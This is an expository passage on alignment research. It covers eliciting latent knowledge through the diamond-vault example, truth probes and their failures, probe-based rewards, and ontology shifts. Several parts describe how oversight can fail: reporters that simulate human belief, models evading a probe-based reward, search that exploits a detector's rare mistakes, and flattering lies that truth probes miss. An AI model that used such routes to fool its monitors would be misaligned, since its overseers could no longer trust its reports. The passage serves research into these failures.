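Another proposal was to penalise reporters for relying on variables that the predictor computes late, because it computes the finished picture last. The breaker imagined a robber who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. The predictor then computes that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether the diamond is gone, so the penalty would favour a reporter that answers from what people will believe.

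A third idea was to have someone operate the vault, try to fool the other engineers and then label the recordings with what really happened. This rules out a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates an extremely careful observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would fail only on tricks that exploit physics no person knows, and the training data can't include those.

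In 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped to make significant progress on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) within a year, and it offered prizes for proposals. *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that uses pairs of worlds with identical video, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so the engineers could reward reporters whose answers differ. A reporter could presumably also earn this reward by reacting to some other difference between the two worlds.

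*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a method in which the model is told during training how good the oversight behind each label was, and is asked in deployment to satisfy an ideal evaluator. In the vault, the engineers might mark some labels "one camera" and others "camera and scale" or "opened the vault". The diamond hypothesis could then explain many of the wrong labels by the weak oversight that produced them, without listing each as an exception. But the model has never seen a label from an ideal evaluator, so it might extrapolate to the truth or to what an engineer with a very large number of cameras would believe.

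### Locating a concept and checking it

The other route is to look inside the network. To train a probe for diamonds, the engineers fit a direction *w* so that

P(diamond | *h*) = σ(*w* · (*h* − μ))

matches their labels. Here *h* is the network's activity on an example, μ is the average activity over all the examples, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A sparse autoencoder finds its features without labels, but the engineers still need examples they trust to choose the feature for diamonds.

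To find out whether the network uses the concept, the engineers add a multiple of *w* to the network's activity, or remove the part that lies along *w*, and see whether the network behaves as though a diamond had appeared or vanished. They should also try a random vector of the same length, because a large enough change in any direction can disrupt a network.

An intervention can't show what the concept is about. If the network uses "looks like a diamond to the camera" in its decisions, adding that direction will also make it act as though a diamond were there. Training a probe on the engineers' 1,000 labels favors the wrong concept by the same 138 bits as training the system itself. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to find concepts without labels, and have mostly tested these methods on the concept of truth. A reliable probe for truth would be especially useful, because engineers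 could give the network the sentence "The diamond is in the vault" and check whether it represents the sentence as true.

### Searching for truth without labels

In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed a method called contrast-consistent search. A language model reads each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and a probe gives each version a probability of being true. Nobody tells the probe the right answers. It only has to be consistent and confident, which means minimising

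[*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min{*p*(yes), *p*(no)}².

The hope was that few things in a network other than its knowledge would have this structure.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can get the best possible score by detecting any yes-or-no property of the questions. Suppose the probe detects whether a question has an even number of letters. It outputs *p*(yes) = 1 and *p*(no) = 0 if the number is even, and the reverse if it is odd. Both terms of the score are then always 0, which is the best possible result. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, so the researchers also ran experiments.

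Researchers asked the language model Chinchilla to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Three unsupervised methods that had worked well without the added words now classified the reviews no better than chance. Two of the methods instead reliably sorted the reviews by the added word, and the third, contrast-consistent search, did so in many runs. The network still represented whether a review was positive, but the added word was more prominent in its activity.

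In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion. The problem of the labeller's beliefs thus recurs even though the method used no labels. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to have similar trouble distinguishing a model's own knowledge from its simulation of someone else's.

Later work supports this. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a newer algorithm on a deliberately impossible task, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The algorithm did no better than guessing, since a model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. This is partly reassuring, because a method that finds concepts already prominent in a model shouldn't find an arbitrary rule. But it also means the engineers can use the method only if the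 concept they want is already prominent.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) found that elicitation methods can miss a concept that is present in a model if something else is more prominent. When the prompt asked whether political claims were factually correct, all but one of the methods gave answers that agreed more with the claims' political leaning than with their accuracy. The study also covered methods that learn from easy labelled examples and then move on to hard ones, which is close to ARC's original plan for the reporter. When the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods of both kinds tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness.

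### How general are truth probes?

Training a probe on statements that people have checked avoids some of these problems. Such probes can be extremely accurate on new statements of the same kind. They are usually scored by the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 means every pair is ranked backwards.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes to detect truth at every layer of several models. In the main model, Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on such sentences from layer 4 of 32. But between layers 4 and 10, it scored close to 0 on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", calling the true ones false. In these layers, most of what the probe had learned reversed when a sentence contained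 "not". The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Probes could detect truth in arithmetic only at later layers, and they were less reliable when the model had to keep track of intermediate results.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give a formula for how well a probe carries over from one setting to another. Let α be the cosine of the angle between the concept's directions in the two settings, *d* the distance between the average positive and negative example in the new setting, and *s* the spread of examples along the probe's direction. Then, roughly,

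error rate ≈ Φ(−α · *d*/2*s*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose *d* is four times *s*. If the directions are the same, the probe makes about 2% errors. At an angle of 60 degrees it makes 16%, and at a right angle it is guessing. If the directions are opposite, it is wrong 98% of the time, much like the early-layer probes on sentences with "not". The engineers would train their probe on ordinary days and need it on the day of a robbery, so α between those two settings is the number they most need to know. They can't measure it without examples of robberies.

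In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes for truth also detect lies told to please a user. In their main model, Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, such as facts about the world or about fictional characters, worked well on the others. They then collected cases in which the model answered a science question one way by itself but changed its answer after a user with impressive qualifications disagreed. On these lies, the same probes scored about 0.55, hardly better than guessing.

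A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each of them, including the flattering lies. Ying and colleagues conclude that networks have some directions that represent truth in general and others that work only for particular kinds of data. This gives some support to the idea that truth is a single concept a network could share with people. But to find the general direction, the researchers needed labelled examples of the lies that the narrower probes had missed, and they warn that even broadly trained probes may miss new kinds of deception.

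Shifting a smaller model's activity along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds it gave to correct answers over incorrect ones by about 5% on average, while shifting it along the general direction lowered them by about 7%. The effects are small, and the test used only factual questions, which favours directions learned from facts. Still, the direction that best detects a concept may not be the one the network uses, and engineers would have to attach a goal to the one it uses.

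### Redirecting a planner

Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search requires a planner whose goal researchers can replace without changing anything else. Some of the best evidence about learned planners comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Researchers have trained networks to play it by trial and error, with no planning procedure built in.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes to read the agent's plan for itself and for the boxes, square by square. The researchers then added the probes' directions to the agent's activity at chosen squares. In one level where the agent would normally take a short route, this changed its internal plan, and its later moves changed as expected. This is much better evidence that the agent plans with these concepts than the probes' accuracy alone.

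*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes a network that performs better when it has extra time to compute before it moves, as a planner should. With six extra steps of computation, it solved 6.9% of levels that it otherwise failed, but failed 2.2% that it otherwise solved. The probe with the most influence on its behaviour predicts which way each box will move. These predictions are not quite a complete plan, because they leave out the order in which to move the boxes and the route between them. In one level, the network kept putting a box on a target, taking it off and replacing it with another box.

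These interventions change the plan but not the goal. To test retargeting properly, researchers could take a network trained to push boxes onto targets, change one internal representation so that the network tries to push them into a corner instead, and see whether it can solve levels it has never seen. This might well fail, because the goal in Sokoban is always the same, so training doesn't favor storing it separately from the shortcuts the network has learned for reaching it. A language model that follows thousands of different instructions may be a better candidate, because it has to represent the current instruction somehow.

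Wentworth doesn't expect current editing methods to be good enough to attach a goal to a concept. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, he considers slightly editing a simple component of a network's weights that seems to correspond to a concept. Like single neurons, these components turn out to represent several concepts, so an engineer who used one to specify a goal would attach the goal to all of them.

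### A probe as a reward

Researchers can use a probe to train a network without finding a planner inside it. Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of networks, did this in *Features as Rewards* (2026). They wanted the language model Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims in long answers. Checking every claim with a stronger model and a web search is expensive, so they trained probes to imitate the checker.

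One probe picks out the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model must keep, withdraw or correct it. Two more probes score the withdrawal or correction, and these scores form part of the reward. The rest of the reward comes from the original model's assessment of whether the response is readable and on topic. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, would have cost an estimated $344,000.

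The full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. This figure combines several effects:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims unprompted | 10 |
| Corrections left in the text make the rest of the answer more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections resolve the claims they are about | 13 |

The original model's reduction was roughly 31% with the same monitoring and its own corrections left in the text, so much of the benefit didn't depend on training against a probe. The 10 points are the clearest evidence that the reward changed what the model does unprompted.

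Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final results. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand, but strictly speaking the probes learned what Gemini would accept after a web search. The label calculation suggests that the probes would also learn any predictable mistakes Gemini makes, and these would not show up in the 58% figure.

A model could also earn this kind of reward by changing its internal activity so that the probe no longer detects its false claims. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which read the trained model's text. The trained model could still learn to write false claims that the probes would miss on the frozen copy, so they looked for side effects. The trained model made about as many factual claims as before (63.4 per answer, against 63.6), and in a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs,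 Gemini preferred its answers 50.9% of the time. They conclude that learning to be accurate was easier than evading the probe in this case, but accept that further optimisation could change this.

### Searching for the detector's mistakes

Further optimisation is a problem because a search for the highest score is also a search for the probe's mistakes. Suppose one answer in 10,000 fools the probe completely and scores higher than any honest answer. If a system generates *n* answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, the probability that it keeps a fake is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, because a single fake among them is enough.

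| Answers compared | Chance of choosing a fake |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 32 | 0.3% |
| 256 | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | more than 99.99% |

Prasad and colleagues tested this kind of selection on corrections by the original model, choosing the best of up to 256. The results kept improving as the number of corrections grew, and at 256 the probes beat the model's own written grades by nearly 15 percentage points. That is impressive because it means the model's activity contained a better ranking than the model could express. But a probe with the flaw in the table would have passed the same test, because the fakes would still have been rare.

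More direct forms of search find mistakes much faster than random sampling. For example, a probe reading the layer that Feather and colleagues matched would give the same score to a real photograph of a dog and to its metamer, even if people couldn't recognise the metamer. Evidence on language models is more mixed. Ying and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cundy and Gleave which, according to its title, found that training with lie detectors "can induce honesty or evasion".

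Wentworth argues that imprecision is not the real problem. Suppose that a score *f* is within ε of the true value *u* for every possible outcome. Let *x* be the outcome with the highest score and *y* the one with the highest true value. Then

*u*(*x*) ≥ *f*(*x*) − ε ≥ *f*(*y*) − ε ≥ *u*(*y*) − 2ε,

so maximising the score loses at most 2ε, however hard the system searches. The trouble comes from scores that are good approximations in most cases and hopeless in a few. Goodfire's probe for false claims, for example, scored 0.94 on the usual scale, but this is an average over ordinary answers and puts no limit on how wrong the probe can be about a strange one.

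*The Plan − 2023 Version* also gives an example of a definition that holds up under any amount of search. Engineers who want a device to leak no secrets by radio can require zero mutual information between the signal and the secret, which ensures that no eavesdropper can learn anything from the signal. Requiring zero correlation is not enough. If the secret X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the device broadcasts X², the correlation is zero, yet an eavesdropper learns whether X is 0, which is about 0.92 bits of information. Wentworth hopes to find definitions as robust as zero mutual information for other concepts. Nobody has such a definition for a diamond, and a direction fitted to examples falls far short of one.

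### Goals that aren't detectors

Some alignment researchers reply that a system can have a goal about diamonds without trying to maximise the output of a diamond detector. Suppose the system predicts that the diamond has an 80% chance of staying in the vault if the vault is guarded, but only a 30% chance if a photograph is hung in front of the camera. The photograph would guarantee that the camera shows a diamond. If the system ranks plans by what it expects to happen to the diamond, it will guard the vault. It will also reject a plan to tamper with its internal detector, because it can foresee that it would then believe the diamond was still there when it was gone.

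This is a good answer to the worry that any system with an internal detector will try to fool it, but the answer depends on the goal having attached to the diamond variable. It also doesn't address unintentional errors in the system's forecasts. If the system compares a million plans and badly overestimates a few of them, the top-ranked plan is likely to be one of those few. Because the system isn't trying to fool itself, it has no warning of the error.

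The defenders can answer that a sensible system wouldn't compare a million plans. People who care about their children think of a few reasonable things to do and pick one, rather than searching every possible action for the one that scores highest on some internal measure of their children's welfare. With so few options, the freak cases rarely come up. A system that can estimate how unreliable its forecasts are in strange situations could also avoid plans that lead to them. In one version of this view, the aim is a system that makes a lot of diamonds without trying to maximise the number.

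The company would lose little by accepting this, since it only wants one diamond to stay in one room. But even if the system searches gently, a robber with enough time and money could test one replica after another on a copy of the system until its concept of a diamond failed.

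## Does a concept still pick out the same thing when the system's model of the world changes?

Suppose engineers attach the system's goal to the right concept of a diamond. As the system keeps learning, its world model may change so much that it no longer contains the kinds of things the goal refers to. This is called an ontology shift. For example, if the goal counts carbon atoms and the new model doesn't treat atoms as basic objects, it may be unclear what the system should count.

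### Diamonds before and after nuclear physics

*Ontology identification problem*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes a hypothetical system with unlimited computing power whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Its designers know about atoms but not about anything inside them. In the system's world model, each atom is a basic object with a number for its element and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. Carbon is number 6, so the goal is to maximise how many number-6 atoms are bonded to exactly four other number-6 atoms.

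The system then sees experiments showing that atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics. A sensible system would conclude that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along, redefine its goal in those terms and carry on making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and reports no known formula for it.

The system in the example can't take this step, because it can only consider universes made of basic atoms. The simplest such universe that fits the experiments contains an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the system's webcam. The system therefore tries to make more diamonds in the imaginary universe outside the computer. It isn't obvious what the system would do, but it would have no reason to make diamonds in our universe.

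Allowing the system to believe in quantum universes doesn't help if the goal stays the same. Suppose the system gives a probability *p* to universes made of basic atoms, and its goal assigns the same value *c* to every outcome in any other universe. If U(*a*) is the amount of diamond it expects from action *a* in a universe of basic atoms, the difference in expected value between two actions is

*p* · [U(*a*) − U(*b*)] + (1 − *p*) · (*c* − *c*) = *p* · [U(*a*) − U(*b*)].

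Even if *p* is one in a billion, the system will choose its actions entirely for their effects in universes that almost certainly don't exist.

A realistic system would model the world at several levels, not only in terms of atoms. It might reason about aerodynamics in terms of wings, chemistry in terms of atoms and nuclear engineering in terms of nuclei. According to Arbital, the problem will therefore probably appear long before the system discovers any new physics, when it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

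One possible solution is a program that searches the world model for anything with the structure of a diamond and runs again after each update. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, any good world model would contain a category for the program to find. If the program found several, the system could ask its programmers which one they meant. But the system's concept of a programmer also has to pick out the same people after the update. If it learned that programmers consist of carbon atoms, it may be unable to find any programmers once it models the universe as quantum fields.

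A commenter on the article thinks the problem arises only because the example defines a goal by hand inside a fixed model of physics, which nobody should do. A system that learned what "programmer" means from experience could use the same method to work out what it means under the new physics. This is a good reason not to write goals by hand, but the relearned concept would depend on the same kinds of signals as the original, with the same ambiguities.

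Ontology shifts have mixed effects on people's values. Physics students don't usually change their taste in art after a course on quantum mechanics, but people who stop believing in God sometimes change their goals a great deal.

### A corridor with an extra square

To translate a goal automatically, de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, compares how the old and new models behave. Each model has a finite number of hidden states, and both have the same possible actions and observations. A map φ takes each new state *s* to a probability distribution over the old states *r*. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it maps to:

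U_new(*s*) = Σ φ(*r* | *s*) · U_old(*r*).

The method also uses a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones. With good maps, either model could stand in for the other. You could translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, translate the result back, and get nearly what the new model predicts. In symbols,

ψ · T_old · φ ≈ T_new,

where T is the table of probabilities for moving between states after a given action. The observations should match too, and so should predictions in the other direction. A program adds up all the mismatches and adjusts the maps to reduce the total.

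In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best maps the program found, first for this goal and then for the goal of standing on the third square from the left.

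| New square | Old square it maps to | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal translates cleanly, partly because the agent can see when it is at the right end. The agent can't tell the squares in between apart by what it sees, and the method matches the new middle square almost equally to two old ones. If the goal had been old square 3, the method would give the new middle square about half the value of new square 4. The method can't check whether the person who set the goal would agree.

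Even the right end may not be the correct target in the new corridor. In the old corridor, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" are the same square, but in the new one the right end is square 5 and three steps from the left end is square 4. The old goal only assigned a number to each square, so it doesn't show which description the designer had in mind. De Blanc considers the right end the most plausible answer but allows that someone might choose the square next to it.

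The program also found several pairs of maps that no small change would improve, and de Blanc reports the best result from ten runs. A round trip through the maps nearly recovers the original information for the ends, but one that starts at the new middle square returns there only 28% of the time, so de Blanc's description of the maps as nearly recovering the original information holds only for the ends. He calls the method ad hoc, and it would take too much computing power for large models.

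The method has particular trouble with a perfect replica of the company's diamond. Suppose the old model has one state in which the original is in the vault and the robber has the replica, and another in which the replica is in the vault and the robber has the original. If exchanging the stones changes none of the model's predictions, then for every pair of maps there is another pair that swaps these states and scores equally well, even though the company cares which stone it has.

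### Does carbon-13 count?

*How toy models of ontology changes can be misleading* argues that some of these questions have no answer. Suppose a system learned its goal from arrangements of carbon-12, the ordinary form of carbon, some of which were diamonds, along with examples of other elements. It then encounters carbon-13, which has one more neutron. The paper points out that counting carbon-13 diamonds toward the goal and ignoring them both fit everything the system learned, so any method that chooses between them must add an assumption.

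For real diamonds, the examples would settle whether carbon-13 counts. About 1.1% of natural carbon is carbon-13, so any ordinary stone that the engineers label as a diamond contains some. If only carbon-12 counted, an atom would qualify only if it and its four neighbours were all carbon-12, as about 0.989⁵, or 95%, of the atoms in an ordinary diamond are. A system with that goal could do better by replacing the company's stone with a purer one. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* avoids the problem by defining a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has, but the designers have to know about neutrons to write that definition.

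The problem is harder for concepts that involve values. Arbital compares the question about carbon to whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone who thinks of minds as indivisible may never have had to decide how much to care about a creature that has only some parts of a human mind. Even a complete description of a chimpanzee's brain would not settle that question. An ontology shift can therefore require a moral judgment, and a system that redefined "person" on its own would be making that judgment for people.

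### Which scientific concepts survive?

Wentworth and Lorell apply their theorems to changes in scientific theory. Suppose an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and a new theory's latent variables explain all the interactions between those parts. If a concept in the old theory is a natural latent over the two parts, it must be a function of the new theory's latent variables. They suggest that scientists could check whether their concepts are natural latents to judge whether those concepts are likely to survive in future theories.

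They mention Newtonian gravity and general relativity as an example but don't work through it. The Sun's mass can illustrate the argument. In Newton's theory, the cube of a planet's average distance from the Sun, divided by the square of its orbital period, is nearly the same for every planet and proportional to the Sun's mass. Measured in Earth's distance and Earth's year, this ratio is about 1.000 for Mars and 1.001 for Jupiter. Observing either planet is enough to work out the Sun's mass, so the redundancy condition holds. If you already know the mass, observing Mars tells you almost nothing more about the ratio for Jupiter, so mediation approximately holds too.

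General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of space and time, which looks nothing like Newton's theory. But the two theories make nearly the same predictions for Mars and Jupiter, so general relativity must somehow contain the Sun's mass. In general relativity, that mass determines the curvature around the Sun. Newton's force, which acts instantly across empty space, is not a basic part of the new theory. Physicists can recover it only as an approximation, when gravity is weak and objects move slowly.

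The theories disagree about Mercury, whose point of closest approach to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. The theorem's assumptions fail for those observations, although the concept of the Sun's mass survived. A system with a goal stated in Newton's terms would not know in advance which of its predictions were wrong, so it would not know where the theorem's guarantee applied.

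Caloric is a concept that didn't survive. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, which nobody could create or destroy. The theory correctly predicts that equal amounts of water at 20°C and 80°C mix to give water at 50°C. But in 1798 Count Rumford reported that boring a cannon produced heat for as long as the horses kept turning the machine, whereas a fluid stored in the metal should have run out.

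Temperature survived this change, but the total amount of caloric in an object did not. The theorem never guaranteed that it would, because experiments like mixing water showed only how much caloric moved from one object to another. The predictions would have been the same if every object had contained an extra unit. Nobody could work out the total by observing either sample of water, so the total failed the redundancy condition.

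Suppose an inventor in 1780, when many scientists thought heat was a fluid called caloric, had built a system to keep as much caloric as possible in a house. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* suggests that someone who values warmth can, on learning that heat is disordered kinetic energy, attach their feelings about warmth to that energy. The system could do the same and keep the house warm. But if its goal was to preserve the world's total supply of caloric, nothing in the new theory would match that goal.

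### A mind that thinks in quantum fields

The theorem guarantees only that a concept is a function of the new model's variables, and the system may never compute that function. Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) illustrates this with an AI that models the whole world in terms of quantum fields, the basic entities of particle physics. It can predict people perfectly, but it never reasons with the concept of a person, a company or a diamond. To give it an instruction about a diamond, engineers would need a full description of the diamond in terms of quantum fields.

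Wentworth uses the example to explain his disagreement with Yudkowsky. His best guess is that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects AI systems to have alien concepts, at least where it matters. Wentworth gives this view a 10–20% chance of being right. If it is, he thinks almost every technical approach to alignment fails. For instance, an AI that wanted to keep humans around would want whatever fitted its own concept of "humans", and might replace us with something that takes fewer resources to keep around.

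One commenter replied that such an AI could surely learn to think in human terms when it needed to, just as physics graduates can solve a mechanics problem without using quantum theory. Wentworth, who said he was playing devil's advocate, asked why it would do so. He argued that, to pass an exam, it could simulate the examiner as a physical system and write whatever produced the highest mark, without considering what the questions mean.

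The commenter then asked why this matters if the AI behaves as well as one that understands people. Wentworth answered that "well" depends on the goal, which is in the AI's own terms. If someone asks it to improve a company in ways that people would accept after long deliberation, its concepts of "company" and "accept" could differ from people's in unfamiliar situations.

No real system could work this way. Describing the exact quantum state of just 300 particles with two possible states each can take 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Wentworth doesn't expect a strong AI to simulate the whole world like this. The practical question is whether other models of the world could be efficient enough to use but still very different from ours. Another commenter argues that such models must exist because any model that makes much smaller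 errors than people do would have to use different concepts.

Yudkowsky's reply beneath the essay was more moderate than the view Wentworth attributed to him. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects bigger differences in concepts related to action, and the biggest in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, "easy to understand" is reflective because an AI may have nothing like human effort. He considers human values and corrigibility heavily reflective too. He also guessed that more of his disagreement with Wentworth was about whether training can reliably direct an AI at anything. Wentworth doubted this because he doesn't expect ordinary training to do that either.

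A year and a half later, Wentworth agreed that an AI wouldn't use the concept "easy to understand" the way people do. He thought "easy for a human to understand" might still be a natural concept for any mind that has to predict humans, though he wasn't confident.

Yudkowsky may be fairly optimistic about the diamond case. In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, recalled that Yudkowsky had expected AI developers to solve ontology identification along the way, because he thought carbon atoms in a diamond were a stable concept. The former researcher wasn't sure whether Yudkowsky still thought so.

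### What happens when the humans are gone?

Another commenter argued that the quantum-field AI would be dangerous mainly when nobody is there for it to predict. Suppose its developers train it to match a philosopher's moral opinions. While the philosopher is in the room, the AI can predict what they will say, and the developers can correct its mistakes. Once the philosopher has left, the AI has to work out what they would have said. How it does this depends on what it was tracking during training, which could have been the philosopher's beliefs, the sound waves in one part of the room, or the contents of a computer's memory. There would still be sound waves in that part of the room after the philosopher left, but they would no longer express anyone's opinions.

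A critic with a background in machine learning found this unconvincing, arguing that an AI trained to predict text would have had constant practice at working out people's opinions from quantum fields. Developers also routinely hold back some data to check that a system works on examples it hasn't seen. If the system got worse after release, the company would lose money and have a strong reason to fix it. The critic added that somebody could always be present, and that a system trained on so much English would probably have a reliable way to translate between its own concepts and English.

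The first commenter answered that the held-out data come from the same sources as the training data, so both contain the same accidental patterns. When the philosopher is absent, the correct answer never exists outside the AI's predictions, so nobody can check the predictions against it and notice an error.

The critic is probably right that tracking one room or one computer would fail early, because documents written by many people in many places would expose it during training. That variety helps less with a pattern that holds for all the documents, such as the fact that somebody actually wrote them. No test can include an opinion that nobody ever gives, so developers would have to rely on knowing which concept the AI uses.

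### Do concepts persist through training?

Today's systems change mainly when developers train them further. In the experiments that fine-tuned copies of one network on different kinds of bad advice, the direction for misaligned behaviour found in one copy also worked in the others, so it can't have moved far in any of them. This is some evidence that a concept can stay stable through further training, but fine-tuning on a small dataset is a mild test compared with the training that makes a model much more capable.

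Longer training can change more. The vision networks that researchers trained to imitate human judgements ended up with quite different broad categories. The new categories were more like human ones, but other training could make them less so.

Much larger language models matched people's broad categories about as well as BERT did, but most of them were worse at matching people's judgments of how typical an item is of its category. As models get larger, agreement with people on broad categories therefore seems to hold up better than agreement on typicality. However, this evidence compares different models rather than following one as it grows, and BERT differs from the newer models in design as well as size.

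Familiar features in a large model can also be misleading. One commenter on Wentworth's essay argued that the features sparse autoencoders had found in Claude and GPT-4 were pretty conclusive evidence for natural abstractions. The GPT-4 study's first author replied that many features that look interpretable have no simple explanation that accurately predicts when they activate. Even with 16 million features, the autoencoder captured only enough of GPT-4 to match the performance of a model trained with 10% of the computing power. Engineers who tracked all those features through an update could still miss changes in what the autoencoder didn't capture.

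Small changes can also add up. Suppose a goal depends on a fixed direction in the network's activity, and each round of training turns the concept's real direction by 10 degrees, each time into a new dimension. After *n* rounds, the cosine of the angle between the two directions is (cos 10°)ⁿ. If the distance between the average positive and negative example is four times their spread, the formula from Yang, Saxe and Latham gives these error rates:

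| Rounds of training | Cosine of the angle | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.98 | 2% |
| 20 | 0.74 | 7% |
| 50 | 0.47 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.22 | 33% |

An engineer who compared only the latest two versions would see almost no difference at any stage. The problem could be less serious if the rest of the network adjusts along with the concept, since training changes both at once. Engineers could also find the direction again after every round, as Arbital suggests for a program that searches for diamonds. They would need new trusted examples each time, including examples of any tricks that the system had learned to recognise but they had not.
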